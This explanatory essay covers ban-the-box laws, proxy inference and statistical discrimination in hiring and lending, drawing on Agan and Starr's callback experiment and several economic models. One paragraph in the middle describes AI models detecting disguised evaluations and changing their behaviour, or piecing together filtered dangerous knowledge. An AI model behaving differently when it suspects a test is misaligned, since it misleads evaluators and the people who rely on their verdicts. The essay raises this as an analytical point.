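# Hiding Information from Decision Makers, and the Guessing from Proxies That Follows

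## What is proxy inference, and where does it arise?

Proxy inference means estimating an unobserved fact from observable features. Insurers and doctors do it every day. It becomes a policy problem when someone deliberately hides the fact. For example, laws in many US states keep criminal records off job application forms, developers of lending software leave out the borrower's race, and researchers who test an AI model try to keep it from detecting the test. The remaining information usually contains traces of the hidden fact, and a human or machine decision maker can use them to recover part of it.

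Suppose a chain restaurant in New Jersey is hiring kitchen staff. Its application form used to have a box to tick for anyone with a criminal conviction, but the state then passed a ban-the-box law, which stops employers from asking about criminal records on the first application. Scott Weber and Terrell Washington apply, both in their early twenties and with similar work histories. The manager would rather not hire anyone with a record, but can no longer see whether either man has one. The manager believes that convictions are more common among black men, guesses from the names that Washington is black and Weber is white, and calls only Weber back.

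Both applicants are fictitious and come from Agan and Starr's *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), an experiment on this worry. The manager's belief has some basis. *Ban the Black Box*, a 2019 note in the Washington University Law Review, estimates that about one in three adult black men in the United States has a felony conviction, compared with eight percent of all adults. Whether real employers behave like this manager is a disputed empirical question.

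In *Ban-the-Box “Statistical Discrimination” Studies Draw the Wrong Conclusions*, the National Employment Law Project (NELP), an advocacy group, objects that no employer needs to speculate, because ban-the-box laws only delay the question about criminal records. NELP is right that no state forbids criminal screening altogether. Depending on the state, an employer may ask after an initial screening of applications, at the interview or when making a conditional offer. But interviews take time, and Doleac and Hansen (2016), in *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, describe employers who want to avoid people with records and so decline to interview anyone who seems likely to have one. Even a short delay can harm applicants if employers decide whom to interview by guessing who has a record.

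### Signals, proxies and discrimination

A signal is any observation that gives a decision maker imperfect information about a quality they care about. For the restaurant manager, that quality is reliability. A conviction is an imperfect signal of it, since people change. A one-year gap in a work history is another signal.

A proxy is a visible feature that carries information about a hidden one, as a neighbourhood does about race. The manager uses two proxies in turn, inferring race from the name and a criminal record from race. Each step makes the guess less accurate. Even if the manager infers Washington's race correctly, and even if the one-in-three figure holds for applicants as young as he is, a manager who assumes that such applicants have felony convictions will be wrong two times out of three.

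The manager guesses deliberately, but proxy inference can also be an unintended by-product of fitting data. Suppose a bank trains a program on past loans to predict who will default. If zip codes help predict default and also correlate with race, the program's scores will probably correlate with race too, even though the bank never gave it data on race.

People disagree about what counts as a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, finds no settled definition among programmers and little consistency among judges, who have treated ancestry and geography as proxies for race but have declined to do the same for some hairstyles strongly associated with it. Intuition is also a poor guide, because a person's online purchases may track race more closely than their zip code does. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a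 narrower test for when using a proxy amounts to discrimination. The trait must be neutral on its face, its use must disproportionately harm a protected group, and it must be useful for prediction *because* it correlates with the protected characteristic. Shopping at a men's clothing store meets the last condition if it predicts car insurance claims only by revealing the customer's sex. Income is harder to classify because it correlates with race in the United States but also directly affects whether a borrower can repay.

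The manager's reason for rejecting Washington also matters. Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to the real or supposed average of their group because information about the individual is lacking. The manager does this by reasoning that black applicants are more likely to have records. Taste-based discrimination means treating a group worse out of dislike, whatever is known about the individual. A manager who dislikes black people would reject Washington with or without the box. Both motives can lead to the same rejection, but given proof that Washington has a clean record, only the manager who was guessing about records would call him.

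Sources differ on whether guesses based on mistaken averages count as statistical discrimination. In their summary for the Cato Institute, Agan and Starr include both accurate and inaccurate generalisations about groups. *Ban the Black Box* uses the term only for guesses with a statistical foundation. By that definition, an employer who assumes that black applicants use more illegal drugs is simply prejudiced, since surveys have found roughly equal use among black and white Americans. The wider definition is easier to apply, because employers seldom know the true rates and researchers seldom know what employers believe.

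A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions the law restricts. Federal lending law covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among other things. Neither that law nor Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, lists criminal records. An employer may therefore reject someone for a conviction in many circumstances where rejecting them for their race would be illegal.

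US lawyers divide discrimination into disparate treatment and disparate impact. *National Enforcement Plan (FY2025)* (2026), from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, equates disparate treatment with intentional discrimination, and describes disparate impact as unintentional disparities between groups that arise from an employer's neutral policies. Rejecting Washington because his name suggests that he is black is disparate treatment, even if the manager's statistics are good. The standard example of disparate impact in this field is a railroad that refused to consider anyone with a criminal record beyond a minor traffic offence. In *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1975), a federal appeals court noted that the rule disqualified black applicants at more than twice the rate of white ones, and held that the railroad had shown no business necessity for a ban that ignored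 what the crime was.

Proxies fit this division badly. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, class proxy discrimination as a particularly pernicious subset of disparate impact. Under *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that the federal consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, published in April, the lending statute does not cover disparate impact, but it still forbids neutral criteria that work as proxies if someone designed or applied them to favour or disfavour people by a protected characteristic. A lender who picks zip codes to keep out black borrowers therefore breaks the rule, but one whose program arrives at the same scores by fitting old data, without anyone intending it, apparently does not. In employment, Title VII still covers disparate impact, but the EEOC announced in June 2026 that it would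 no longer bring or continue lawsuits on that basis.

The Supreme Court may soon change part of this. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026), an Associated Press report from October, describes a case the justices have taken from Montgomery County, Maryland. The school district there began considering the poverty level of applicants' schools when it filled places at selective middle schools. The share of Asian American students, who were clustered in more affluent schools, then fell. A group of parents alleges that the district designed a race-neutral rule to produce a racial result. Lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American students were still not underrepresented compared with the pool of applicants. The question before the Court is whether people who claim that a neutral policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm to prove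 intentional discrimination.

### What people hide, and who pays for the guess

Ban-the-box laws and laws that stop employers from using credit reports hide a relevant fact about an individual. Legislators hide the fact, and employers or landlords then guess it, using membership of a group as the proxy. The usual reason for these laws is to give people a second chance. *Ban the Black Box* opens with Beverly Harrison, who worked for the city of Dallas for twenty-eight years, retired, and took a job as a school crossing guard. Eight days later she lost that job because of a nearly forty-year-old assault conviction from when she was eighteen. Supporters argue that an employer who has already spent time on an applicant will be more willing to hear how the offence happened and what has happened since, and that long-term unemployment is among the strongest predictors of reoffending. Privacy is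 another reason, since a credit report reveals much that has no bearing on most jobs.

Wrong guesses in this setting mainly harm people with clean records who belong to a group with a high conviction rate. Before the law passed, Washington could show he had no conviction by leaving the box blank. Now he can't do so at the stage where it matters most. A white applicant with a conviction may gain from the same guess. So the people the policy harms can be different from the people it was meant to help, and both may live in the same neighbourhood.

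With predictive models, the hidden information is usually group membership. Developers leave protected attributes out of a model's inputs in the hope that it will not discriminate, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* gives the examples of hiring algorithms without gender, race or age and credit scores without race or gender. Employers do something similar when they strip names from CVs to stop prejudice among human readers. Both practices are often also meant to comply with the law. But while the restaurant manager used race to guess at a record, a model can do the reverse and use postal codes, schools and previous jobs as a stand-in for race. The institute considers it practically impossible to identify every such proxy when a model has many inputs.

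Wrong guesses harm people whose features resemble those of a group the model scores badly. A woman who buys her clothes at a men's store may pay a man's insurance premium. A white borrower in a mostly black zip code may get the same low score as the neighbours. Correct guesses also do harm, because race was left out so that it would not count.

People also withhold context from AI models, mostly language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A company may delete an applicant's name before a model rates the CV, for privacy or fairness. A developer may remove documents about topics such as dangerous pathogens before training, so that nobody can use the finished model to help make a weapon. An evaluator may disguise a test of honesty or obedience as ordinary work, since the evaluator learns little if the model behaves well only when it thinks it is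 being tested. In each case the model guesses at what is missing, perhaps from the applicant's hobbies and phrasing, facts scattered across the remaining training documents, or a scenario too neat to be real.

Who is harmed depends on what the developer or evaluator withheld. If a model misjudges who an applicant is, the applicant suffers. If a model pieces together dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking sources, its correct guess puts the public at risk. A model that correctly detects a test and adjusts its behaviour misleads the evaluators and harms the people who later rely on their verdict. A model may also mistake a real situation for a test and act with less care toward the people in it.

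How much guessing is acceptable therefore depends on the reason for hiding the information. A second-chance law may still help more people with criminal records find work even if some employers guess who has one, though it matters a great deal whom those guesses hurt. Filtering dangerous material can be worthwhile even if it only makes the knowledge slower and harder to recover. A disguised test leaves much less room for guessing, because one reliable clue may be enough to reveal that it is a test.

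### How researchers measure guessing

Employers rarely admit to guessing from a man's name whether he has a criminal record, and they may not notice that they do it. Researchers therefore infer it from patterns of decisions. Much of the evidence about hiring comes from two research designs.

A correspondence study is an experiment that sends out fictitious applications differing only in chosen details and compares the replies. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications to private employers in New Jersey and New York City, some in the months before each place's ban-the-box law took effect and others in the months after. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively white name and one with a distinctively black name. They took the names from birth records and dropped unusual ones so that employers would not read the names as signs of social class. They randomly chose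 which applicants had a felony conviction, a year out of work, or a high school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma. For eight weeks, they logged every voicemail and email that asked an applicant to call back or come in.

Because the researchers assigned these details at random, a large and consistent gap in callbacks between the names must come from how employers interpret them. A survey of real applicants can't establish this as cleanly, because real applicants differ in many ways that the researcher never sees. But the men in the experiment are fictitious, so it stops at the employer's first reply and cannot show who ends up with a job.

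A difference-in-differences comparison uses real outcomes to compare the change over time where a policy began with the change where it did not. Suppose that 70 percent of young men in one state have jobs before a new law and 66 percent after it, while in a neighbouring state without the law the share falls from 72 to 71 percent. Employment fell by four percentage points with the law and by one point without it, so the law's estimated effect is a loss of three points. Measuring each state against its own starting level removes lasting differences between them, and subtracting the neighbour's change removes the effect of anything that affected both states equally, such as a recession. Doleac and Hansen made this kind of comparison for ban-the-box laws, using the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of US households.

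The calculation depends on the assumption that employment in the two states would have moved in parallel without the law. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether employment in the states moved together in earlier years, and whether anything else changed at about the same time in the places that passed the law. If a state adopted ban-the-box just as its construction industry was collapsing, the calculation would count the lost construction jobs as an effect of the law.

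## What does theory predict when a signal is removed?

Removing a signal can raise a group's chances of being hired, lower them, or lead the employer to hire no one. The result depends largely on what else the employer can see and how selective the job is. A small example with invented numbers produces all three outcomes.

### A hiring example

Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. Ten applicants in A and thirty in B have a criminal record. An employer values a worker without a record at 100 and a worker with one at 60, and calls anyone whose expected value is at least 90. The employer knows only which group each applicant belongs to and how common records are in each group.

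If the employer can see records, it calls the 90 people from A and 70 from B who have none. Group membership then makes no difference, because the employer values A and B applicants with clean records equally.

Now suppose a law hides the record but the employer can still see the group. An A applicant has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96, and a B applicant has 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. The employer calls everyone in A and nobody in B. The 70 people in B with clean records lose their callbacks, and among people with records, only the ten in A gain.

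If the employer can see neither the record nor the group, all 200 applicants look alike. One in five has a record, so each applicant has an expected value of 92, and the employer calls everyone.

Employers can usually still see other information about applicants, such as an address. Suppose the applicants come from two neighbourhoods of equal size, one 80 percent B and the other 20 percent B. In the mostly-B neighbourhood, 26 percent of applicants have records, which gives an expected value of 89.6. In the mostly-A neighbourhood, 14 percent do, which gives 94.4. The employer calls everyone from the mostly-A neighbourhood and no one from the other, and so calls 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B without considering anyone's group.

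| What the employer sees | Calls to A | Calls to B | Calls to people with records | Employer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record | 90 | 70 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Group only | 100 | 0 | 10 | 600 |
| Neighbourhood only | 80 | 20 | 14 | 440 |
| None of these | 100 | 100 | 40 | 400 |

The last column adds up how far the value of each person called exceeds 90, taking 90 as what a worker costs.

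If the bar rises from 90 to 95, an employer who sees records makes the same calls as before, and one who sees only the group still calls all of A. An employer who sees neither values everyone at 92, so they called every applicant at the lower bar but now call nobody. Showing this employer the neighbourhood doesn't help, because even applicants from the better one are valued at only 94.4. By this logic, hiding records should work better for jobs that most applicants could fill than for selective ones.

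### The weight on the group average

Most signals are less clear-cut than a box on a form. In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps described an employer who sees a test score that measures a worker's skill with some error. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated and criticised his model, and their version became the standard one. The employer's best prediction is a weighted average:

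predicted skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × individual score

Here γ is the test's reliability, equal to the variance of skill within the group divided by that variance plus the variance of the test's error. It ranges from 0 for a worthless test, where every member of the group gets the same prediction, to 1 for a perfect test, where the group average has no effect on the prediction.

With several signals, precision, which is one divided by the variance, is easier to work with. If skill and errors follow normal distributions and the errors are independent, each piece of information gets a weight proportional to its precision. Suppose skill varies within a group with a variance of 100, an interview has an error variance of 100, and a record check has an error variance of 50. The precisions are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, for a total of 0.04. The group average therefore gets 25 percent of the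 weight, the interview 25 percent and the check 50 percent. Without the check, the total precision is 0.02, and the weight on the group average rises to 50 percent.

Suppose two workers both have a true skill of 60, and the interview and the check both measure it correctly. The first worker's group averages 50 and the second's averages 40. With both signals, the employer predicts 57.5 for the first worker and 55 for the second. Without the check, the predictions are 55 and 50. The predicted gap between two equally skilled workers doubles from 2.5 to 5, although the employer is no more prejudiced than before.

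A group can also lose when its average is as high as another group's, if the remaining signals measure its members less accurately. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college admissions test, predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white ones. Suppose two groups both average 50, but interviewers judge one of them less accurately, so that its interviews have an error variance of 300 instead of 100. Removing the check raises the weight on that group's average from 30 to 75 percent. If the employer calls only people with a predicted skill of at least 60, it calls about 12 percent of each group when it has the check, but about 8 percent of the group with the better interviews and 2 percent of the other when it doesn't. The second group loses more because the check was the main way for its strongest members to stand out. Alexander Bartik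 and Scott Nelson applied this kind of reasoning to bans on credit checks in hiring.

The pull toward the average harms people who are better than their group's average and helps those who are worse. With a low bar of 40, removing the check therefore raises the share called from about 88 percent of each group to 92 percent of the group with accurate interviews and 98 percent of the group with noisy ones.

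Aigner and Cain doubted that noisy tests explained much of the pay gap between black and white workers. If employers simply pay people their predicted skill, a noisy test leads them to underpay a group's strong workers and overpay its weak ones, but the group's average pay still matches its average skill. Noise lowers a group's average pay only in combination with something else, such as a hiring bar or employers' dislike of risk. Aigner and Cain thought the gap between black and white workers with equal schooling, perhaps 10 to 30 percent, was too large for dislike of risk to explain.

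### The same pull without the group

In Aigner and Cain's model, the employer sees each worker's group and uses it. Reich (2023) proves in *The Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* that a similar result can occur even when the decision maker never sees the group.

Suppose a lender predicts applicants' ability to repay from financial data. Because the data are incomplete, they can't fully distinguish applicants of different ability, and the predictions cluster more closely around the average than true ability does. Reich shows that if the data explain all of the difference in average ability between two groups, each group's predictions cluster around that group's own average. Under normal distributions, an applicant's expected prediction is then (1 − γ) × group average + γ × true ability, where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the data capture. This has the same form as Aigner and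 Cain's formula, but here the group average enters through income, debts and other data that differ between the groups, without the lender explicitly including it.

The condition is that knowing someone's group would add nothing to a prediction from the data. The effect is weaker where the data explain only part of the difference between groups. In the hiring example, neighbourhood explains only part of it, because B applicants have more records than A applicants on the same street. The employer's predictions based on neighbourhood average 93.4 for A and 90.6 for B. These are closer together than the true averages of 96 and 88. Even so, the chance of a callback for an applicant with a clean record is 80 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B.

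Reich illustrates the problem with a US Census Bureau survey, using only total assets, total debt and monthly income to predict who paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills in every month of 2014. Reich then compared people who had studied beyond high school with people who had not. Among those who paid every bill, the less educated were less likely to qualify for a loan, whatever cutoff the lender chose. Among those who missed payments, the better educated were more likely to qualify.

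According to Reich's theorem, a lender can remove the disadvantage of creditworthy people in the lower-average group in only two ways. It can approve more members of the group than their share of good borrowers would suggest, or it can predict their outcomes more accurately. Reich favours better predictions and calls the approach "Affirmative Information". In a simulation, the lender collected much richer data on the less educated applicants alone, including household finances, food security and family structure. Creditworthy people in that group got more loans at all but the most lenient cutoffs, the better educated did about as well as before, and the lender's profit rose, leaving aside the cost of the extra data. This approach is the opposite of hiding information, and it leaves disadvantaged applicants with less privacy because they have to reveal more about their lives than everyone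 else.

### What the employer loses, and where it looks next

In the table, the employer gains most when it sees records and least when it sees nothing. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that, more generally, a decision maker with correct beliefs never does worse, on average, with more information. As Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025) explain in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, she can always ignore the extra information.

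If the applicants stay the same, an employer with correct beliefs cannot gain from a ban on information, so any benefit must go to someone else. Legislators pass second-chance laws to help people with records, so this is hardly an objection to those laws. A regulator who cares more about fairness than the employer does may have good reason to ban an input, a case that Annie Liang, Jay Lu and Xiaosheng Mu have analysed. But an employer that loses from a ban has a motive to look for a substitute for the banned information, and group membership is an obvious one.

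Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that this motive appears under quite general conditions. In their model, a college or an employer ranks applicants by a value that depends on features such as grades and essays. Group membership has no effect on the value once all the features are known. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants increases as value rises. The decision maker then drops some features and gives all applicants who now look the same the average of their values.

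Before simplifying in this way, a decision maker who cares only about quality has no use for group membership. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, after the simplification, splitting each lump by group raises the average quality of the selected applicants for some numbers of places and never lowers it. The split also reduces the disadvantaged group's share of the places in some cases, and never increases it.

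Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Disadvantaged students who write excellent essays can no longer show them to the college. If students from poorly funded schools are less likely to write strong essays, the college also has a new reason to mark down every applicant from those schools, because it can no longer read what each one wrote.

In one of their worked cases, a good student needs both strong grades and a strong essay. Suppose 90 percent of advantaged applicants have strong grades and 80 percent have strong essays, compared with 10 and 20 percent of disadvantaged applicants, and that grades and essays are independent within each group. If the college reads essays, it gives applicants with strong grades and strong essays the same rating whatever their background. If it doesn't, it estimates an 80 percent chance that an advantaged applicant with strong grades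 is a good student, and a 20 percent chance for a disadvantaged applicant with the same grades.

The theorem leaves open the possibility that disadvantaged applicants do *better* than under full information if the college drops the essay and also ignores background. In the same example, suppose the two groups are equally large and the college has places for 37 percent of applicants. Disadvantaged students get under 3 percent of the places with full information and 10 percent when the college goes by grades alone. Many policies of hiding information are meant to produce this result, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge the intuition. But they also prove that for any simple rule of this kind, another rule does at least as well on both quality and the disadvantaged group's share, and sometimes better on both. Here the college could first admit disadvantaged students with both strong grades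 and a strong essay, then fill the remaining places from everyone else with strong grades. To do that, it must read the essays of disadvantaged applicants, much as Reich's lender collects extra data on them.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan interpret ban-the-box laws as a simplification of this sort. Their proof assumes that the decision maker knows the true average of each lump, and shows only that an incentive exists. Title VII prohibits American employers from acting on that incentive when the group is a race, and some employers would not want to.

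### When beliefs about groups are wrong

An employer with a false belief can do better with less information. In the hiring example with its original bar of 90, suppose that only twenty of the B applicants have records, but the employer still believes that thirty do. If it can see records, the mistake is harmless, and it calls the eighty B applicants who have none. If it can see only the group, it values B applicants at 88 on average when they are really worth 92, so it wrongly rejects them all. Its gain is 600, all of it from A. If it can see neither the record nor the group, it calls everyone, and its true gain rises to 800 because it can no longer act on the false belief. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that beliefs are correct.

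Hiding the group helped here, but the false belief mattered because the record was hidden. In the signal model too, an employer relies less on a stereotype, accurate or not, when it has more information about the individual. If an employer underestimates a group's average skill by ten points, each member's predicted skill is 2.5 points too low when the employer has both the interview and the check, and 5 points too low when it has only the interview.

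In Escudé and colleagues' model, firms compete for workers and pay each one what they expect that worker to produce. Better information about individuals affects a group's average pay in two ways. It lets firms match people to suitable tasks, which never lowers average pay. It also reduces the influence of firms' prior beliefs, which raises average pay for groups that firms underrate and lowers it for groups they overrate.

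In one example from Escudé and colleagues, firms have two tasks. The demanding task is worth 1 if a skilled worker does it and nothing if an unskilled worker does, while the easier task is worth 0.75 and 0.25, respectively. Three quarters of a group are skilled, but firms believe that only one quarter are. With no information about individuals, firms give everyone the easier task and pay them 0.375 each. With full information, average pay more than doubles, to about 0.81. If instead one quarter are skilled and firms believe three quarters are, full information cuts average pay from 0.75 to about 0.44. Hiding information therefore harms an underrated group and may protect an overrated one. This result requires that skilled workers be better at every task and that better-looking signals indicate higher skill. Even under those conditions, Escudé and colleagues find that more information about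 everyone can widen the pay gap between two equally skilled groups.

How much this matters depends on whether mistaken beliefs last. Aigner and Cain thought they would not, because firms that judge workers more accurately should expand at the expense of firms that misjudge them. They allowed for an exception if all employers make the same mistake. Mistaken beliefs can also last because, as in the hiring example, an employer who never calls anyone from B never finds out how B applicants would have performed. Escudé and colleagues cite evidence that such errors exist, including a study in which users of the question-and-answer website StackExchange appeared to misjudge the relative abilities of women and men. They also count Agan and Starr's experiment as evidence that employers misperceive racial differences in crime.

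### When applicants respond

The models so far take applicants' skills as given. In *Ban The Box?*, Patty and Penn (2022) let people decide whether to acquire skills based on how they expect employers to treat them. Their two groups are people with and without a felony conviction. The groups differ only in how many members have the means to become qualified, on the assumption that people with convictions have generally had fewer chances to learn job skills. The employer pays a fixed wage, has correct beliefs, and uses a test that is equally accurate for both groups. The test can prove that an applicant is qualified, prove that the applicant is unqualified, or give an ambiguous result.

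Consider a numerical example that fits their model. A qualified worker is worth 100 to the employer, an unqualified one is worth nothing, and the wage is 50. Becoming qualified costs 20 for people who have the opportunity and more than the wage for everyone else. The test exposes 80 percent of unqualified applicants but gives definite proof for only 20 percent of qualified ones. There are as many people with a record as without one. Half of those without a record have the opportunity to qualify, compared with 18 percent of those with one.

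At these values, the employer hires someone with an ambiguous result only if at least half of such applicants are qualified. If it can see records, it turns away applicants who have a record and an ambiguous result, because even if everyone with a record who could qualify did so, only 47 percent of their ambiguous results would come from qualified people. A person with a record who pays 20 to qualify then has a 20 percent chance of earning 50, an expected return of only 10. So nobody with a record qualifies, and the employer hires none of them.

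If the record is hidden, the employer faces a combined pool in which 34 percent can qualify cheaply. If they all do, 67 percent of ambiguous results come from qualified people, so the employer hires applicants with ambiguous results. Qualifying then guarantees a job and leaves a worker with 30 after the cost, while an unqualified applicant is hired one time in five and averages 10. People with records who can qualify cheaply therefore do so. They gain, people without records are no worse off, and the employer makes a small profit on its new hires.

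The employer could not have achieved this by promising to be lenient. If an applicant with a known record had an ambiguous result, the employer would do better to break the promise, and applicants would expect that. An employer that doesn't know who has a record has to treat applicants with and without records alike. Blackwell's theorem still holds for a fixed set of applicants, but here the ban changes how many applicants are qualified.

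The good outcome depends on what people expect of each other and on the numbers. With the record hidden, there is also a possible outcome in which the employer rejects every ambiguous result because nobody qualifies, and nobody qualifies because the employer rejects every ambiguous result. Patty and Penn assume that, where several outcomes are possible, people settle on one that both sides prefer. With less favourable numbers, the good outcome is no longer possible. If only 25 percent of people without records and 10 percent of those with them can qualify easily, the employer rejects ambiguous results from the combined pool, nobody qualifies, and hiring stops. The ban then keeps people without records out of jobs they would have been given if the employer could have told them apart.

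The model does not include race. Patty and Penn suggest running it separately for white applicants and for applicants of colour, which represents an employer who can see race but not records. If enough people in the white pool can qualify and too few in the black pool can, a ban helps white applicants with records and hurts black applicants without them.

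## Did ban-the-box laws increase racial discrimination?

Ban-the-box laws probably led some employers to favour white applicants more strongly when choosing whom to call back. The evidence for this comes mainly from Agan and Starr's experiment. It is much less clear that the laws reduced employment among black men. Studies of employment have produced conflicting results, and the ones with the most data find no clear effect.

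### What the laws require

The first ban-the-box law took effect in Hawaii in 1998. By 2021, 37 states and about 150 cities and counties had such laws, but most cover only government jobs. NELP lists 15 states, including California, Illinois and New Jersey, and 22 cities and counties whose laws also cover private employers. Since 2021, the federal Fair Chance Act has barred federal agencies and contractors from asking about criminal history before a conditional job offer.

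Much of the growth in ban-the-box laws came after 2014. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) calculates the share of men aged 25 to 34 without a four-year degree who lived somewhere with such a law.

| Year | Any ban-the-box law | Law covering private employers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 15% | 1% |
| 2014 | 38% | 9% |
| 2019 | 68% | 26% |

Several of the employment studies use data that end around 2014, when the laws still left nearly all private employers alone.

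Employers can ask about criminal records earliest in Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico, where they may ask as soon as the applicant has submitted the initial form, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Illinois makes employers wait until they have scheduled an interview, New Jersey until after the first interview, and New York City until they have made a conditional offer. Jobs for which another law requires a background check, such as police work and childcare, are exempt.

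About half of the state and local laws also call for employers to weigh a record as the EEOC recommends, for example by considering how serious the offence was and how long ago it happened. The rest mostly govern only when an employer sees the record. For this reason, CSG Justice Center's *Expanding Access to Public Employment for People with Criminal Records* describes the laws as a foundation that can reduce hiring disparities only slightly on its own.

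### Callbacks before and after the box

Agan and Starr sent fictitious applications for entry-level jobs, mostly at chain restaurants and shops, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect in New Jersey (March 2015) and New York City (October 2015). Each store received up to four applications, with one pair sent before the law and another after it. Each pair had one black and one white applicant. Half the applicants had a felony conviction for a fairly minor property or drug crime, such as shoplifting or possession. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, a draft by Agan and Starr (2016), gives the fullest breakdown of the results and analyses 14,640 applications to 4,292 stores.

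The box does keep people with records from getting a first call, as ban-the-box laws assume. Employers that asked about records were 63 percent more likely to call back applicants without a conviction than applicants with one (13.4 percent versus 8.2 percent). Drug and property convictions reduced callbacks by about the same amount. Earlier, smaller experiments had suggested that a record harms black applicants more than white ones, but Agan and Starr found no significant difference.

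Only 37 percent of the applications sent before the laws had the box. Employers who used it called back 11.1 percent of white applicants and 10.9 percent of black applicants. Employers who didn't use it called back 12.5 percent of white applicants and 9.4 percent of black applicants. The larger gap is consistent with employers using race to guess who had a record, but the two groups of employers might also differ in other ways.

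Agan and Starr used a triple-difference design, which adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences. They measured how much the gap between white and black callback rates changed at employers that had to remove the box. They then subtracted the change over the same months at employers whose forms the law didn't affect, nearly all of which had never had a box. At the affected employers the gap grew from 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points, a rise of 3.2. At the others it shrank by about half a point. The law therefore widened the gap by an estimated 3.7 points. Adjusting for the applicants' other characteristics and for the mix of chains gives estimates from 3.6 to 4.1 points.

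The best-known figures come from the final article, Agan and Starr (2017), which was published online before the 2018 journal issue. White applicants to employers with the box received 7 percent more callbacks than similar black applicants before the law and 43 percent more after it. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* gives the underlying callback rates. Before the law, the white rate was 0.8 percentage points above a black rate of 10.7 percent. Afterwards, it was 4.4 points above a black rate of 10.4 percent. The 2016 drafts give 45 percent instead of 43, based on stores that received all four applications. Across all affected employers in the August draft, the white advantage after the law was 36 percent.

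The sixfold growth in the gap is so large partly because the gap started near zero. The rise of about four percentage points is easier to interpret, and it is still large when employers call back only about 12 percent of applicants. The estimate is rather imprecise, though. The p-values are mostly around 0.04, meaning that if the laws had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this large about one time in 25. The separate estimates for New Jersey and New York City are too noisy to be very informative.

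Agan and Starr had no data from earlier years to check whether the racial gap had moved in parallel at the two sets of employers. They argue that parallel movement is plausible because a chain's head office usually designs the application form, while local managers decide whom to call. Seasonal hiring patterns are also less likely to explain the results, because they would have had to work in opposite directions in New Jersey and New York to produce a similar result in both. The New Jersey applications went out in winter and then in late spring, and the New York ones in summer and then in winter.

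The next table uses the draft's figures to show who gained and who lost at the affected employers. Callbacks rose by 1.3 points at unaffected employers over the same period, so the last column subtracts 1.3 from each change.

| Applicant | Callback rate with the box | Callback rate after removal | Adjusted change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White, no record | 13.8% | 15.0% | −0.1 |
| White, with a conviction | 8.8% | 15.0% | +4.9 |
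| Black, no record | 12.7% | 11.0% | −3.0 |
| Black, with a conviction | 8.4% | 11.0% | +1.3 |

After the law, applicants of the same race had the same rate because employers could no longer tell who had a record. White men with convictions gained the most, and black men without convictions lost the most.

### What employers seem to believe

We can use the table to roughly estimate what share of applicants employers assumed had a record. With the box in place, a conviction cut a black applicant's chance of a callback by 4.3 percentage points. After the box was removed, the callback rate for all black applicants was 3 points below the old rate for those with clean records, after the adjustment, which is 70 percent of the 4.3-point drop. If employers reduce callbacks in proportion to the chance that an applicant has a record, they were acting as though 70 percent of these black men had one.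 The same calculation for white applicants gives about 2 percent.

These numbers are crude because each comes from a few small differences in callback rates. But Agan and Starr reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 draft. They estimated, according to NELP, that employers assumed more than half of young black applicants had a felony conviction.

The real rates are much closer together. Agan and Starr used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which follows a group of Americans born in the early 1980s and includes questions about their convictions. Among young men without college degrees, 29.4 percent of black men and 24.7 percent of white men had been convicted of a crime. At age 22, the figures were 18.5 and 15.7 percent, according to the 2017 draft, and almost none of this gap remained among men with similar schooling. The racial gap in felony convictions among all American adults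 is far wider, and employers may have that gap in mind. They don't seem to adjust it for applicants with the same schooling, work history and kind of neighbourhood.

Employers also gave almost no weight to whether an applicant had a high school equivalency certificate or an ordinary diploma, and removing the box didn't significantly change that. In the same survey, 43 percent of young men with the certificate had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18 percent of those with the diploma, so an employer guessing from accurate statistics would have paid more attention to the certificate than to the name. A year out of work seemed to count for more after the box was removed, by about 2.5 points, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

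Exaggerated beliefs can also reduce a group's total callbacks. Suppose again that employers cut callbacks in proportion to the share of applicants they assume have records. If they guess that share correctly, hiding records moves callbacks from people without records to people with them, and the group's total stays the same. The total falls only if employers guess too high. Agan and Starr applied the changes in the table to the real conviction rates of 29.4 and 24.7 percent, and found that black callbacks would fall by 1.7 points overall while white callbacks would rise by 1.1. By the same arithmetic, black callbacks would stay the same only if 70 percent of black applicants had records.

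Some of the results in the table could arise without employers guessing about black applicants. Agan and Starr note that some employers may refuse to call black men out of dislike and also refuse anyone with a record. Removing the box would then help white men with convictions and make no difference to black men. But this can't explain why black men *without* records lost callbacks, so the case for guessing depends heavily on that loss. The experiment was too small to test the loss separately. The callback rate for black men without records fell by 1.7 points, and the fall reaches 3 points only after adjusting for the general rise in callbacks.

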